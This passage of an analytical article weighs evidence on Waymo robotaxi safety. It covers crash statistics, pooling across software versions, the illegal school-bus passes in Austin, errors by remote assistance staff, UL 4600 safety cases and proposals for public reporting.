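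Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries so that a system with few injuries but many deaths can't appear safe. That is sensible, but the combined percentage isn't an estimate for deaths. Good driving also does little to protect a car that is hit while stopped at a red light, so Waymo's deaths may well fall by less than its serious injuries. Liu suggests the two could also differ because robotaxi passengers may be less likely to wear seat belts, though Waymo says it requires them. Piper's bet still seems a good one, but only on the direction of the effect, because its size is unknown.

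The same few crashes can also make Waymo look bad. Miller describes a 2026 report by a Hunter College research program and the advocacy group Open Plans, which found that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Waymo's rate was based on only three crashes, one of which was the San Francisco pileup. With so few crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, even if the New York rate is exact.

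### Whether old miles still count

All these calculations treat Waymo's miles as the record of a single driver, although the software keeps changing. The federal report on the Tempe crash lists version 10 of the driving system (Platform Aeronaut, *NHTSA SGO crash report*, 2025), and a report from May 2026 lists version 11 (Platform Aeronaut, *NHTSA SGO crash report*, 2026). Koopman told Zipper he worries that bad software could turn the fleet into "a death machine" next Tuesday, so he wants companies to restart their mileage counts after major updates. Liu also doubts that it is fair to judge versions 1.0 to 3.0 together.

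Waymo replies that splitting the data would leave too few miles in each part, and that researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, such as automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers. It adds that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. Waymo drove more than half of the 271 million miles after September 2025. Victor says every major update goes through simulation, road testing and a readiness review.

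Pooling miles across software versions is fine for estimating the benefit so far, though Koopman is right that it can't guarantee the next release's safety. But restarting the count with each release would make deaths almost impossible to measure. Even with no fatal crashes, each version would need about 168 million miles to show that it was better than the human rate of one per 56 million miles. At the current pace, that would take ten months without a major update.

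Injuries would reveal a bad release much sooner than deaths would. At its published rate, Waymo should have about three injury crashes a week. If an update made its cars only as safe as human drivers, there would be about 15, and the company would probably notice within a week or two. But a rarer fault that killed someone without first causing a run of lesser crashes could escape both this check and the testing before release. Cummings has suggested that a faulty update might explain why Waymos drove past stopped school buses, and Waymo declined to address that possibility directly.

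### Deaths per mile and deaths per person

Koopman also questions measuring safety per mile. "Civilized countries look at car deaths per capita instead of car deaths per mile," he told Zipper. A safer car lowers deaths per mile, but if people travel more because of it, deaths per person may not fall.

City totals can't yet show whether Waymo reduces deaths. Streetsblog NYC (2026) noted that traffic deaths in San Francisco rose from 26 in 2023 to 27 in 2025, as Waymo expanded there. But at the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about one death over all the miles Waymo has driven in the Bay Area, so even a perfect record wouldn't noticeably change the city's figures. Nationally, human drivers covering Waymo's 4 million miles a week would cause fewer than three of the more than 36,000 traffic deaths each year. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, told The New Republic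 that Waymo's safety data seem impressive but that its scale is "tiny" compared with what would be needed to reduce deaths.

Extra travel would matter more if robotaxis became common. In Zipper's example, driverless cars are 20 percent safer but increase total driving by 30 percent, so crashes rise by 4 percent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). The arithmetic is correct if driverless cars do all the driving, but Waymo reports a much larger reduction in injury crashes than 20 percent.

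Waymo replied that driving would have to grow by over 80 percent to cancel the benefit. This understates its case on injuries, where it could drive more than five miles for each human mile it replaced before losing the safety benefit. For deaths, the estimated break-even point is only about 2.1 miles for each human mile replaced. That estimate is imprecise because it is based on just three fatal crashes in about 360 million miles. About half of Waymo's miles in California are empty, so a ride that replaces a trip in someone's own car adds roughly two miles of Waymo driving for each human mile it removes. By that estimate, the extra driving would cancel almost all of the reduction in deaths. A ride that replaces an Uber trip would preserve more of the reduction, because it also removes the Uber's empty miles.

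## Single incidents, remote staff and the call for independent audits

Between August 2025 and mid-January 2026, Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, at least 24 times. None of those passes counts in Waymo's crash statistics, because the cars didn't hit anything. Koopman nevertheless thinks they amount to "a collapse of Waymo's safety argument."

### Averages and particular dangers

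In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation, not only on average. A motorist with a clean record still gets a ticket for passing a school bus, even if no child was hurt. If a company's cars can't handle a situation this clear-cut, he thinks the company should keep them out of it.

He has also developed the idea with William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) propose treating safety as a set of constraints a system must satisfy, of which low overall risk is only one. They imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, and pedestrians would have good reason to object to it. They also point out that NHTSA looks for patterns of incidents that it can tie to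 a specific defect, and hasn't historically weighed those patterns against a vehicle's overall record.

The standard is harder to apply when the right behavior is less obvious. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car's reduced impact speed demonstrated its safety benefit, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with. According to Education Week (2026), NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave in school zones, especially at pickup and drop-off times.

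A reader of Koopman's newsletter suggested that robotaxis might be worth accepting if they are less safe in a few rare situations but prevent many deaths and injuries overall. Koopman replied that nobody will know the overall effect at scale for years. He conceded that judging robotaxis incident by incident may not be best on purely utilitarian grounds, but said it is "what society will demand in practice."

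The fate of Cruise, Waymo's former rival, gives some support to that prediction. In October 2023, another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged the victim about 20 feet while pulling over. As Zipper recounts, regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about the crash, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

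Asked about its cars illegally passing school buses in Austin, Waymo replied that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers, as quoted in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. This would be a strong defense if Waymo could not have achieved the lower injury rate without the illegal passes. That depends on what went wrong and what Waymo would have had to give up to keep its cars away from school buses.

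### School buses in Austin

The first known case of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus was in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm, while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation that October. Because Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought there had probably been other cases.

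Waymo explained the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features to stop them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

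Cummings conjectured that a flawed update might be responsible, and Waymo's account largely supports this for the first wave of passes. Koopman doubts that the account is complete, because many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed. He speculates that Waymo had moved to end-to-end machine learning, in which a trained system handles everything from sensor data to driving. He expects such systems to do well in ordinary traffic but to be hard to correct in unusual situations. Waymo hasn't confirmed that this was the cause.

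Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and November 17. On November 20, the Austin school district's lawyers wrote to the company that they knew of 19 passes, five of them after Waymo wrote on November 5 that updates were in place. In one, a student was still in the road, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). Some of the cars in those five passes may not have received the update yet. In December, Waymo filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

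The district also lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses for a four-hour test. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's transportation director said there were "another two or three violations" afterward. By mid-January, the count was 24, an increase of five in about eight weeks, compared with 1.5 a week before the letter, although the schools were closed for part of that time. A Waymo vehicle illegally passed another school bus on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

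In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). At least 14 of the 24 passes on Austin's January list happened before or during the installation, so NHTSA is probably counting many that aren't on that list. It keeps its total confidential.

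The query makes Waymo's early assurances look premature, although it does not establish that the fix failed. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer vacation.

### Better or worse than human drivers?

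In December 2025, Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman thinks the Austin figures show the opposite. Waymo had 24 violations with about 200 cars, or 12 per 100 cars. Human drivers had about 7,000 violations, which he puts at roughly one per 100 cars. He also notes that 98 percent of drivers cited in the first semester were not cited again.

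His comparison leaves out mileage. NHTSA's figures for October 2025 imply that each Waymo drove about 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four times as far as a private car. Adjusting for mileage reduces the ratio from about twelve to about three. The adjusted ratio could be higher, because the 7,000 appears to be a full year's total, while Waymo's 24 came in less than five months.

Waymo's rate of illegal school bus passes in Austin, roughly six per million miles, was about half the national estimate for all drivers. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey that estimated 39.3 million illegal passes a year, or about 12 per million miles driven. But the comparison with Austin's human drivers is more reliable because the same bus cameras recorded both groups. Waymo was probably worse than local human drivers that fall, though by less than Koopman suggests.

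### The demand to stand down

The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused. The district's police chief said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment." In its recall report, Waymo stressed that no collisions had occurred and that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus.

Koopman made the narrower request that Waymo keep its cars away from buses that were loading or unloading until it could prove to school districts that it had solved the problem. He suggested that Waymo could use the districts' lists of stops and times or put safety drivers in the cars.

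The district's version would have had a small downside. Those hours make up about a quarter of the week, and a fleet of 200 cars would drive about 50,000 miles in them. At Waymo's published rates for Austin, replacing that driving with average human driving would add about one injury crash every two months. In that time, at the rate in the district's letter, Waymos would illegally pass about a dozen buses. None of the known passes injured a child, so it isn't obvious which is worse. Koopman's version would have avoided most of the passes while giving up much less driving, and Waymo's pedestrian figures are not a reason to reject it.

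### Remote assistance

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the January 12, 2026, pass in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

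Five human drivers passed the same bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. On these facts, the car was right to stop and the remote agent should not have sent it on, but a competent driver would not have needed to ask whether to proceed.

Cummings had already argued that a company can't show its cars are safe "without including information on the nature of human babysitting." She also conjectures that remote staff may have played a part when many Waymos froze at intersections during San Francisco's power outage of December 2025.

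Waymo's crash rate measures the software and the remote staff together. It already includes whatever good or harm the staff do, so their involvement doesn't make the rate wrong. But if the fleet grew faster than the staff, or the company changed how they work, the old figures would be a poorer guide to the future. Outsiders would need to know how often the cars ask for help and how often the answer is wrong.

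Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies how often remote staff intervene, and all of them refused to say. According to School Bus Fleet, Markey's 2026 report found that only Waymo used staff overseas, and that a substantial share of its remote workforce had no US driver's license. Communication delays varied widely, and each company set its own limit for what was unsafe.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that remote staff help when a car encounters a situation it can't handle on its own. His description doesn't show how much the cars depend on them. Markey's findings about location and licenses seem less important than the missing figures, since the agent who made the January mistake was in Michigan.

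### What a safety case would have to show

Koopman wants companies to justify their cars with a safety case as well as a crash record. UL 4600, the standard he helped write, sets out what that argument has to consider, including damage to property and the environment as well as harm to people and animals. It strongly recommends adding up the risks from different hazards, so that many small ones aren't missed, and provides long lists of things a company might overlook. Because some dangers will come to light only after the cars are on the road, companies under the standard also have to monitor safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the assumptions in the argument still hold, and make changes when they don't.

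UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate. The company writing the safety case decides what "safe" means for its system and must show that the system meets that definition. An independent assessor can check whether the reasoning is sound and the evidence supports it, but has no official pass mark to apply. Koopman and Widen want to limit this freedom by requiring companies to show that the system meets all of its safety constraints, including legal and ethical ones.

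For school buses, the claim might be that a Waymo always stays stopped until the bus turns off its signals. The table shows how a company could support that claim and where the Austin cases would have tested it.

| Argument | Evidence needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognizes a school bus and its signals | Tests with different buses, in daylight and darkness | Waymo tested two cars with seven buses, but more passes followed |
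| No other driving rule can override the duty to wait | Simulation and road tests of each new release | The August 2025 release made some cars move on to avoid blocking the bus |
| Remote staff will not wrongly tell the car to go | Agents' error rates and a check on their answers | An agent gave the wrong answer on January 12 |
| Waymo will notice failures and limit the danger | Passes per thousand bus encounters, with a limit that triggers a stand-down | Waymo detected the problem but kept driving near buses |

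The parking-lot test mostly covered the first row. Waymo could not have learned much from it about the second, because the fault depended on how the software predicted the movements of other road users in traffic.

Waymo relies on its own safety case, which is not the same as claiming to conform to UL 4600. Its recall report does describe the kind of feedback the standard requires. Field monitoring detected the first known event on September 22, an internal committee ordered an urgent fix on October 30, and the last cars received it on November 17. But during those eight weeks, Waymo's cars kept driving near school buses with a fault that made some of them break the law.

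Koopman concludes that nobody should take Waymo's word for the next fix, and that school districts are entitled to watch it being tested. The Austin cases support this conclusion, but they are weaker support for his claim that Waymo's whole safety argument has collapsed, since failing to test one behavior properly doesn't cancel a large measured reduction in injuries.

### The TÜV SÜD audit

When Zipper asked about remote staff, Waymo pointed to an audit it had announced in November 2025. TÜV SÜD, a German company that checks safety and regulatory compliance, had examined Waymo's remote assistance program and concluded that it followed industry best practices.

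The audit is a useful check on how Waymo organizes the work, but a program can follow best practices and still give wrong answers. The January 12 mistake came about two months after Waymo announced the audit's result. Any large operation will make some mistakes, so one doesn't discredit the audit, but it shows why the error rate matters more than a general finding that the program is well run.

After the San Francisco outage, Junko Yoshida, a journalist who covers the car industry, also complained that nobody seemed to know how many remote staff there were for each robotaxi, where they worked, how companies chose them or how much communication delay was acceptable. The NTSB and Markey have since partly answered the question of where they work. But Markey also found that each company sets its own limit on delay, which supports Yoshida's complaint about the lack of common rules.

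### What companies should have to report

The Standing General Order covers crashes, so it does not require a report each time a car passes a school bus without touching anything or blocks a fire truck. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation, it listed one incident from a media report and none from the manufacturer. Austin could count the passes only because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses.

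A driverless car can endanger people without crashing. During the San Francisco outage, stalled Waymos blocked emergency vehicles, and an Austin police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move one. Koopman and Widen count such obstruction as a safety failure, even when the car stopped to avoid a collision.

Waymo's researchers also want better public data, and Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note that the federal crash reports lack mileage. Requiring every company to report its miles would make the crash comparisons easier to check and allow similar comparisons for Waymo's rivals. Cummings's proposal would add remote assistance to the public data, and Koopman's call to "reset the odometer" would mean reporting results for each major software version. To catch something like the Austin passes, regulators would also need reports of serious traffic violations and of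 how many times cars had handled the same situation safely.

Markey has urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and said he was working on a bill to regulate it. The NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations from its school bus investigation, but it cannot make Waymo or NHTSA adopt them.
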